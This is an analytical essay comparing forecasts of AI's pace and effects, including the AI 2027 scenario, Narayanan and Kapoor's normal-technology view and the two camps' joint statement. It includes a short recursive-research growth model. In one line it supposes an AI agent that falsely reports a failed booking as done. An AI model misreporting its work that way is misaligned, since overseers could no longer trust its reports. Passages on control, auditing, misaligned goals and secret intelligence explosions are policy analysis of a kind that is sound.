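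Benchmarks also tend to test the wrong tasks. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. The exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling, but lawyers spend their days on other work. Benchmarks can score how well a model sorts legal requests by subject, because that task has clear right answers. Automating the drafting of court filings would change the profession far more, but a filing has no single right answer to score it against. Narayanan and Kapoor see this pattern in many fields, and conclude that AI researchers consistently overestimate the technology's effects because they look at what is easy to score.

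Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call uplift studies, in which professionals do realistic work with and without a tool. In April 2025 they judged that these studies generally showed modest benefits and that AI helped workers more often than it replaced them, though copywriters and translators had lost many jobs. Their February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser tries to measure the gap between capability and reliability.

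The argument is weaker for a lab that uses AI on its own research. Much of that work is code, which a computer can run and check, and a failed experiment uses up chip time but doesn't endanger lives. Some of the work is therefore more like AlphaZero's chess than like driving. But the research also involves judgments about which experiments to run, and these are as hard to score as a court filing.

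### What factory owners had to rebuild

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electrification, which they take from the economist Paul David. Before electricity, a large engine, often driven by steam, turned a factory's shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The blog essay *AI's three stage revolution* describes how the shaft set the pace of every machine in the building. The machines also had to stand where the shaft could reach them.

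Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same gained almost nothing. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarizing David's argument, explains that the gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the heavy overhead shafts, so the buildings could be lighter and have a single story, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through the plant.

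Factories had to reorganize their work as well as their buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor note that workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so companies had to hire and train people differently and find new ways of controlling production. Industries had to work out the right arrangement by experiment. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics. A delay of the same length after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would end around 2060, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that calculation.

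The history of electricity shows that a better power source can spread widely and still have little effect until people reorganize their work around it. A law firm or hospital that adds a chatbot to its old routines may well be in that position. But an office that rents a language model doesn't have to put up a new building, so the reorganization could go faster. Even with computers and the internet as further examples, this history isn't enough to show whether AI will need ten years or forty.

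### Why they think no threshold matters

OpenAI and other companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) contrasts this goal with the Manhattan Project's goal of building an atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion proved that it worked, and its use changed world politics at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will be able to tell when a company has built AGI, and that nothing sudden will follow.

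They ask readers to imagine a much better version of o3, a model OpenAI had just released that could search the web and use other software. The improved version would always find the right web page and would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many ordinary jobs.

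Defining AGI by its effects doesn't help either. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the world rather than a machine. An AI system can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Automation also changes which work is valuable. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people shift to tasks that machines can't yet do, so some of the most valuable work is always unautomated.

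"AI as Normal Technology" assesses danger by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do by giving it money, credentials or control of equipment. A model can become more capable without gaining any power, and the paper rejects the idea of a critical point after which humans can no longer stay in control. On this view, a company's announcement of AGI, like OpenBrain's in July of the AI 2027 scenario, would give businesses and governments no reason to act, and the company would have obvious financial reasons for making it.

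Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with *AI 2027* about what a lead is worth. They argue that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and that nobody can keep secrets at that scale. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They consider China's lag in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training more important, because a few months' lead in models means little if the benefits take decades. In *AI 2027*, a lead of months can become worth years of ordinary progress, and a secret project can run with only a few dozen people knowing about it. Both of those claims require AI that does most of the research. Without it, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about secrecy.

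### AI that speeds up AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might speed up the invention of methods without limit, and a month later that they could be wrong to doubt it. They doubt that it is close or that it would happen at a single moment. Because developers already use AI heavily to build AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this automation to keep growing gradually. They also expect it to run into limits that clever software can't remove, such as the cost of computing and the need to collect data from people and the real world.

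They also reply that even if all those limits failed, better methods would still have to become products, and people would still have to change how they work. In the guide they say this is why they barely discussed self-improvement at first. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system.

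This reply is strong for hospitals and courts. For the lab itself, its strength depends on how much of AI research needs the outside world, and precedents are of limited use here. Electric motors didn't design better electric motors, but computers did help engineers design better computers for decades without an explosion, which favors the gradual view. Human engineers still made the important decisions throughout, though, and *AI 2027* is about what happens when they no longer do.

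### What they have conceded and sharpened

By September 2025 many readers were warming to the essay because GPT-5, OpenAI's new model, had disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood the essay. Their forecast doesn't depend on how fast capabilities advance, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

This keeps news about models from undermining the thesis, but it also removes an easy way to test it. For other tests, they want data on how many hours people use AI and for what, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents become able to transform a field of work.

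In the same guide they describe their claim as very weak, almost a tautology, because few people would deny that a technology needs products and users before it changes society. The claim is weak in that form, but the forecast of decades is much stronger. It doesn't follow from the existence of stages from invention to adaptation, which could in principle go by in a few years. It rests on the obstacles they list and on the record of earlier technologies.

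Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded several points. They had attributed the feeling that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast to people's bias about their own times, and they now call that a mistake. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to wait until they could afford a computer, and meanwhile learned a little about it at work or at a friend's house. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it makes diffusion feel much faster.

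They also acknowledge that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's technical progress was eerily accurate, but add that he got its social effects wrong, as he has conceded. Their largest concession, in a footnote, is that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. But in the text above the footnote, they report finding many more unsolved research problems on the way to self-improvement than they had realized.

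In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan brought the concession out of the footnotes. He argued that the framework is correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, and the introduction to the published talk gives recursive self-improvement as an example. The original essay had applied the argument for slow effects even to arbitrarily fast progress in methods. The later wording leaves more room for the possibility that *AI 2027* is right, although Narayanan also told the audience why he wasn't worried about it.

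Their other essays of 2026 apply the framework unchanged. In May they asked whether AI's risks call for extraordinary government intervention and urged readers not to skip the hard work of ordinary governance. In June they argued that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. In August they argued from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They plan to finish a book on the framework in late 2026. Later sections discuss the evidence on software engineering and AI research.

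### The AI Futures Project's objections

In 2025, Scott Alexander argued the opposing case in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer point by point, so the closest reply to some of his objections is in the essay he was criticizing.

Alexander argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at hospitals buying sepsis software, which requires committees, contracts and training, but meanwhile doctors were using ChatGPT on their own. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and as a doctor himself he finds the number plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included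 transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11% the year before. The two surveys clearly counted different things. Alexander has shown that people can get around slow institutions, which the original essay underrated, but a doctor checking a treatment plan with a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing a hospital.

Alexander's best objection concerns who has to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are the labs themselves, the government and the military. An AI lab has skilled staff, few regulations and every reason to use its newest model at once. He concludes that the worries about diffusion matter much less there, and that a lab with superintelligence could use it to clear away other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research and deployment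 face external limits, and they doubt claims of superhuman persuasion. But their evidence comes mostly from hospitals, factories and offices, and a lab is not much like any of these. It can adopt a new model without a new building or a change in the law. Apart from limits on chips and data, little in their four stages would slow it down.

Alexander argues that self-driving cars needed two decades, when a teenager learns to drive in a few months, because people learn more from less data. He sees no reason why AI shouldn't catch up with them or pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that learning quickly from few examples may not be a single problem with a single solution. Language models can do it today for some tasks and not for others. They would add that some knowledge, such as whether a drug is safe, takes experiments on people that society won't allow anyone to rush, so Alexander's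 objection works much less well for drug trials than for skills like driving.

Both sides expect research automation to grow gradually, but they mean different things by "gradually". Alexander points out that an exponential curve has no jumps either, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The word therefore doesn't distinguish the two forecasts unless each also specifies how steep the curve is. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the later stages in their account, where they expect products and habits to change at human speed however steeply the methods improve.

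Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about how far AI can surpass people. They doubt that "superintelligence" means much, since people with AI tools get more capable too. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander accepts that chance limits every forecaster but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He notes that the best forecasters anyone knew of in the 1980s were professional pundits, and that researchers then identified "superforecasters" who did better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he misread them as describing a biological limit, when they mean people equipped with the best available tools. They argue that forecasting isn't like chess, where massive computation wins. This is one of the few places where they have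 named tasks on which events could prove them wrong.

Alexander doubts that ordinary security will contain AI if it becomes much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. He agrees that these are useful while AI is near the human level. But he argues that an intelligence agency facing a serious enemy has to worry about whether its own agents are secretly working for the other side, and good passwords don't solve that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controlling AI without first making its goals trustworthy doesn't seem particularly hard. Their answer depends heavily on their view that AI won't far exceed people who have AI tools of their own.

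Alexander also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals as a speculative risk, one whose true probability might be zero. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in early March 2020 described a split between people who extrapolated the growth of coronavirus cases and people who trusted that most alarms come to nothing. Alexander thinks governments should act on their best guess before they are certain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider numerical estimates of such risks too unreliable to guide policy, and prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right. The two camps may disagree less about practical preparation than the argument suggests, and they have been working on a joint statement.

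### Whether electricity is the right comparison

Other critics challenge the comparison itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), one critic suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, the critic included, would like it to be true, and urges them to face how different AI may be from normal technology. The critic makes many of the same arguments as Alexander, with newer evidence. Wishful thinking may explain why an idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. It is still fair to question the comparison, because the forecast that AI will take decades to spread depends on it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

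Narayanan and Kapoor answered much of this in their guide, before the 2026 essay appeared. They write that they would treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also don't think that normal technologies are predictable. Nobody foresaw what cars or social media would do to society, and chatbots have already surprised observers by becoming companions and feeding some users' delusions. This answers Prospect's complaint better than it answers the claim that AI differs in kind, because neither cars nor social media could do the research that produces the next version.

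In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reader describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee company heads leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and wonders how such a system could fall far short of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they included "Normal" to signal that they oppose the view of AI as exceptional.

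"Decades" is also not as slow as it sounds. *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading, points out that before ChatGPT most people would have thought it quite fast for AI to emerge on that timescale. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, so Alexander guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they put whatever follows their scenario 50 to 100 years away. They have not confirmed this.

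## What the two camps agree on, and the views between them

In November 2025 the two camps published the joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor had promised. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on the blog of the magazine Asterisk, lists eleven points on which all its authors agree. The authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

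This agreement helps anyone who has to plan for the next few years. But if both sides expect much the same events until about 2029, those events won't easily show which side is right.

### What they expect before very strong AI exists

The agreement depends on how the authors define "strong AGI". They use it to mean something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

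Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Until then, they expect AI to be mostly a tool that can't work alone for long, and industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust it and build new workflows around it.

Both camps expect that when AI takes over part of AI research, the parts people still do will limit the overall speed, so progress will speed up, but not dramatically. If AI does 80% of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes five times faster. At 50% the speed only doubles, but at 99% it is a hundred times higher. Most of the gain comes from the last few percent, which explains how Kokotajlo can accept modest acceleration now and expect an explosion later. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that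 some of the last few percent consists of waiting for experiments or real-world data, which a better researcher can't eliminate.

The two camps may also mean different things by "dramatically". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms already improve ten times faster than normal in June 2027, before any AI surpasses the best human researchers. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors say AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to get from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

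Both camps expect most existing benchmarks to stop being useful soon, because AI will match or beat human experts on them. They think a single system, without special tuning for each test, could do this by 2027 or 2028 on every ability test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited when they launched their main models of 2025. They disagree about what such scores would show. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure the underlying work poorly, and expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs at which people outperform the best AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept the gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They treat RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

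None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book a flight to London by accident. An AI system might get distracted by the website, fail to book the flight and then report that it was booked. AI can do well on average and still make worse mistakes than any person would, so the authors expect it to be useful mainly where a person can check the work. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix these flaws within ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

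They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than when they published the scenario. Kokotajlo has apparently since abandoned this view. Asked when companies would fully automate AI research in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026), he said 2027 was slightly more likely than not. According to Patel, he also expects superintelligence in 2027.

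Both camps think AI will be at least as important as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most mental work, leaving people to direct it. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will be only as important as the internet briefly before becoming more important than any earlier technology.

### What would change if someone built strong AGI soon

People usually adjust to automation by moving to tasks that machines can't do, but strong AGI would by definition learn the new tasks at least as well as people could. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all", and their framework would have failed or would no longer be useful.

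This concession gives a condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong, but they don't expect a lab working alone to meet it. In their view, strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so a company couldn't create it just by training larger language models. Its developers would need feedback from the real world, which would limit their speed. If strong AGI came gradually by this route, Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could remain helpful along the way, though they don't claim to foresee what the end would look like. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade.

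The two camps agree on what strong AGI would do but disagree about whether a lab can build it without the outside world. A forecast in which a lab keeps its best models to itself depends on the lab being able to do this.

### The policies they share

Five of the points concern what to do now:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly having the wrong goals and shouldn't make alignment the last line of defense.
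- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire people who can test models and follow the industry.
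- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against threats such as cyberattacks.

The auditors matter most for hoarding. The authors want them to test models during training and when it ends, whether or not a company plans to release the models. Audits during training would close the loophole that lets OpenBrain keep the British government uninformed.

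The camps still disagree about how well these measures would work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI can manage its effects even if alignment fails. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. It also holds that handing important decisions to AI might make sense one day, once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe.

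### A secret intelligence explosion

The eleventh point is about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. The authors disagree about whether this will set off an intelligence explosion, but they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for "anything remotely similar".

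Both camps object to secrecy because it hinders oversight and coordination, which people may need however powerful AI becomes. They want companies to tell the public quickly about the latest trends in AI abilities, the rules they try to instill in their models, their alignment and control methods, and any safety incidents and test results.

This is a bigger step for Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because if AI does harm only when people use it, a model that never leaves the lab should be fairly harmless. They could answer that when the company finally uses or sells what it has developed in secret, the sudden jump leaves courts, hospitals and governments no chance to adapt in small steps.

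People can agree that a secret explosion would be bad without thinking it likely. The list also leaves out Kokotajlo's proposal that thousands of outside researchers get access to the models a company uses in-house. The list is still useful to governments, which can ask for this information without first deciding which forecast is right.

### Why a middle position is hard to state

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is surprisingly hard to find a sensible middle position between the two forecasts, though readers often look for one. They consider each forecast a worldview, whose assumptions, vocabulary, reading of the evidence and predictions support one another. The two worldviews include different accounts of how technology changes society, so a reader who combines pieces of both may end up contradicting himself. For the same reason, Narayanan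 and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

A reader might accept that AI will soon learn any job as well as the best human, but also believe that companies will need forty years to reorganize around it. That reader has to explain why the AI couldn't do the reorganizing. Laws might forbid it, for example, but the reader can't simply average the dates from the two forecasts.

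Narayanan and Kapoor also deny being at the skeptical end. They think comparing AI to electricity counts as skepticism only in Silicon Valley, and that their expectations for jobs are at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. They suggest that some readers looking for a middle ground may find that the essay already is one.

Their argument works well against choosing a date between the two camps' forecasts, but less well against answering each question separately. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can consistently accept one set and doubt the other. Several writers hold such mixed views, which don't fall on a single line between the two camps.

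### Very large effects without an early explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, expects AI to transform the economy but doubts that a lab can bring this about alone. He appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They considered an intelligence explosion implausible and expected full automation in 2045 or later, but they were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. At the world economy's usual 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

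Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu why automating all remote work should take another 30 years when chatbots had learned to reason in two. Erdil's estimate covered everything people can do remotely, and Besiroglu would have made it about 20% shorter. Erdil suspects that AI still faces obstacles nobody has noticed, because solving one problem in AI has often revealed another. Even a very large increase in compute might let AI master only one more major area of ability, and possibly not the one that matters most to the economy.

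By November 2026 Erdil had moved some way towards Kokotajlo, and his median date for full automation was now 2040. He told Patel that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly on the likelihood of a software intelligence explosion, which might bring ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because he didn't think the evidence justified more, and said Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

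It wouldn't take much evidence to close the gap between 15% and 50%. If Erdil started at 15% and learned something six times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, he should raise his estimate to about 51%. The two men agreed that the difference was not huge, and that society needs a realistic plan in either case. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and about whether we can infer much about that from today's models, which mostly seem nice.

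Their predictions for 2027 differ enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed.

Erdil's view combines the two forecasts. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects most of the change to come through work across the whole economy. But they expect people to outdo AI in many jobs until at least 2075, while he expects AI to be able to do all of those jobs by 2040.

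### Fast research by many separate services

*AI 2027* describes research by hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, which turns out to have goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI could automate research just as fast without any such agent. He reasoned that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually take over every human task, it can gradually take over all of AI research. The tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. One service might design a network, another build practice tasks, and a third test the result.

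Drexler therefore thinks the phrase "self-improvement" is misleading, because the system that does the improving need not be the one that gets better. Developers can train a translation program on all the text they can find and then sell a fixed copy, which translates well but doesn't learn or plan anything further. People would guide the design of each product, while basic research would run quickly with little supervision. He would also have some services propose designs and others look for faults in them.

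He calls automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and warns that ordinary dangers of AI, such as crime and economic disruption, may arrive sooner than people expect, though his view is easy to mistake for a slow forecast. He thinks automated research is compatible with either strong or weak centralization of the best systems, and accepts that it could open a large gap between the leader and the runner-up.

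But Drexler distinguishes an ability that is enormous by today's standards from one that gives its owner power over others. For example, a company with superhuman hacking tools has power over others only if they lack comparable defenses. He thinks a world that used advanced AI to build its defenses in advance could live safely alongside AI systems with bad goals.

This seems right but incomplete, because the preparation depends on access. If one lab keeps the best systems secret, the rest of the world can't use them to prepare. Drexler's separate services are also less separate if a company runs them all on copies of the same model, because the copies may share faults and even goals. His safeguards work best where the strongest AI is widely available and comes from several sources.

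### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, thinks people debating recursive self-improvement have conflated two things. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railroads carried the materials for more railroads. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, even with the human brain, since parents pass on knowledge but don't design their children's brains.

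Ball, who says he speaks only for himself, sees plenty of weak recursion at AI companies and almost no evidence of the strong kind. He was responding to a METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, working toward goals set by managers. He adds that Anthropic runs much of this research on chips, and that the number of chips depends on how much money it can raise.

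He still expects that weak recursion could produce faster progress over the coming year than anyone has seen, with serious risks in fields such as biology. He wants large AI companies to accept outside evaluators in their development teams, disclose incidents and undergo audits. He also wants laws that keep people in real control of AI companies, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

Ball's distinction is useful, but it doesn't mark the point where a lab could pull ahead. In June 2027, OpenBrain has only weak recursion, with people still setting the direction of its research, yet that is enough to turn a delay of a few months into years of ordinary progress. The boundary is also gradual, because people can specify larger and larger tasks until they specify little more than "build a better model".

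### Why the explosion may matter less than both sides think

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, says the dispute is about whether ideas get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. He thinks we will have to wait to find out, and that the answer matters less than people in San Francisco think.

Smith's first reason is that if an explosion can happen, slowing AI down would only delay it. Progress at half the speed might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could bring one about. He also thinks progress is already so fast that an explosion might be hard to tell apart from it. In three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving, by Patel's account, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

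He also doubts that steady gains in ability produce steady gains in economic output. A technology usually has to become useful enough to be worth adopting, and then productivity rises very quickly for a while in the places that adopt it. He calls these rises "little local Singularities" and cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines.

This is compatible with slow change overall. Suppose each of ten industries doubles its productivity within two years of adopting AI, but the industries adopt it one at a time, four years apart. Workers in each industry would see an abrupt change, but the whole economy would take 38 years to complete it. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about the overall pace while Smith is right about how the change feels.

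Smith's case against slowing down is less convincing. In the two endings of *AI 2027*, slowing down decides whether people keep control. Smith answers that alignment research would immediately fall behind in an explosion. That may be true, but he would need to show that no earlier preparation could help. He also focuses mostly on how fast AI improves, but an industry can't reach his point of adoption if the lab doesn't sell it the model.

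### How planners treat the question as open

In a paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (July 2025) describe five scenarios for policymakers and decline to predict which will happen. The web version, *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios by whether automated research makes AI improve fast or gradually, and by whether one dominant developer or several competing ones control it. These distinctions are close to the questions of speed and access, although several competing developers can all withhold their best models.

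The scenarios are Plateau, in which progress slows; Big AI, in which a few firms dominate; Arms Race, between the United States and China; Diplomacy, in which a scare leads to international cooperation; and Takeoff, in which AI automates its own development. In Takeoff, a fictional company, FrontierAI, runs short of chips to serve its customers and decides in 2027 to keep its newest model for its own use. It later publishes the weights of a model it calls AGI, which is five months out of date by then. A Chinese rival publishes competing models two days later, so keeping its newest model private gives FrontierAI a smaller lead than OpenBrain has.

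Elsewhere, the Centre for Future Generations expects developers of open-weight models to fall behind if progress is fast, because feedback would help closed labs extend their lead. That fits poorly with Takeoff, where the Chinese rival publishes weights and keeps up. But the scenarios are meant to test policies, so they only need to be plausible. The Centre's *AI Preparedness* warns that planners who bet on one future may be unprepared for another, while those who wait for certainty may act too late. Its researchers started with more than forty policies and kept twenty that did well across all five scenarios, such as hiring AI experts into government and using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

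### Four assumptions that separate the forecasts

Most of the disagreement comes down to four assumptions:

1. **Automated research accelerates itself.** AI that does AI research must keep finding improvements faster than they become harder to find, on chips that grow more slowly. The evidence is under "Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up" and "What has been measured inside the laboratories".
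2. **The leader withholds its best models.** It must gain more from using them than from selling them, and be able to keep them from rivals. The evidence is under "Whether labs keep their best models from the public".
3. **Outsiders adopt AI slowly or quickly.** This determines when ordinary companies and their workers feel the effects.
4. **A lab can gain power without that adoption.** It might need only its own researchers and a few government customers, or it might need the wider economy to build things and supply data. The evidence on adoption and on the lab's need for it is under "How fast AI spreads through the economy, and whether the leading lab needs it to".

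The forecast that a lab will keep its AI researchers to itself and pull far ahead requires the first, second and fourth assumptions all to be true. Someone who gave each a 60% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all three at 0.6³, or about 22%. They probably aren't independent, because faster research gives a lab more reason to withhold its models, so that person's estimate should be higher. The third assumption matters to this forecast mainly if the fourth is false.

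In the table, a dash means that a writer's argument doesn't depend on the answer.

| View | Does automated research accelerate itself? | Does the leader withhold its best models? | How fast do outsiders adopt AI? | Can a lab gain power without that adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and the *AI 2027* authors | Yes, sharply, once AI does all of it | Yes, for months at a time | Gradually before strong AGI, then very fast | Yes, with government help |
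| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradually, within limits outside the lab | They doubt that secrets would last | Over decades | No, because power depends on what people allow AI to do |
| Erdil | 10 to 20% chance of an explosion within three years | – | Median of 2040 for AI that can automate everything | Doubtful, since he expects growth to come from wide automation |
| Drexler | Yes, through many separate services | Possible either way | – | Only over rivals without comparable AI |
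| Ball | Yes, but with people in charge so far | – | – | – |
| Smith | Unsettled | – | In bursts, as AI becomes worth adopting | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | Differs by scenario | Yes in Takeoff | Slowly in Plateau, fast in Takeoff | Differs by scenario |

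## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up

The forecast that one lab will pull ahead in private depends on something like Good's intelligence explosion, but automating AI research doesn't guarantee one. Even if AI did all the research on its successors, progress could keep slowing if each improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the last. Economists describe the balance between research effort and this rising difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces growth.

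### The loop as an equation

Let A stand for the level of a lab's software. If A doubles, the lab can run twice as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips. Let R stand for research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep software growing by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, their percentage gains shrink as the software gets better.

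While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the lab can hire researchers and buy chips. Once AI does it, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A and dividing by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

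Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software | Months taken if r = 1.2 | Months taken if r = 1 | Months taken if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| All five | about 23 | 30 | about 47 |

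A lab with an r of 0.7 still makes its software 32 times as efficient in just under four years, but that pace gives rivals time to catch up.

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It requires the generation time, meaning the time taken to go once round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the example, the twentieth doubling takes about 13 days, and a lab that needs three months to train a model can't put each improvement to work that quickly. Ord points out that growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and that kind of acceleration would be enough for the forecast of a runaway lab.

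### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, so economists estimate it from the years in which people did nearly all the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if software has been improving at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the border between AI research that speeds itself up and AI research that doesn't.

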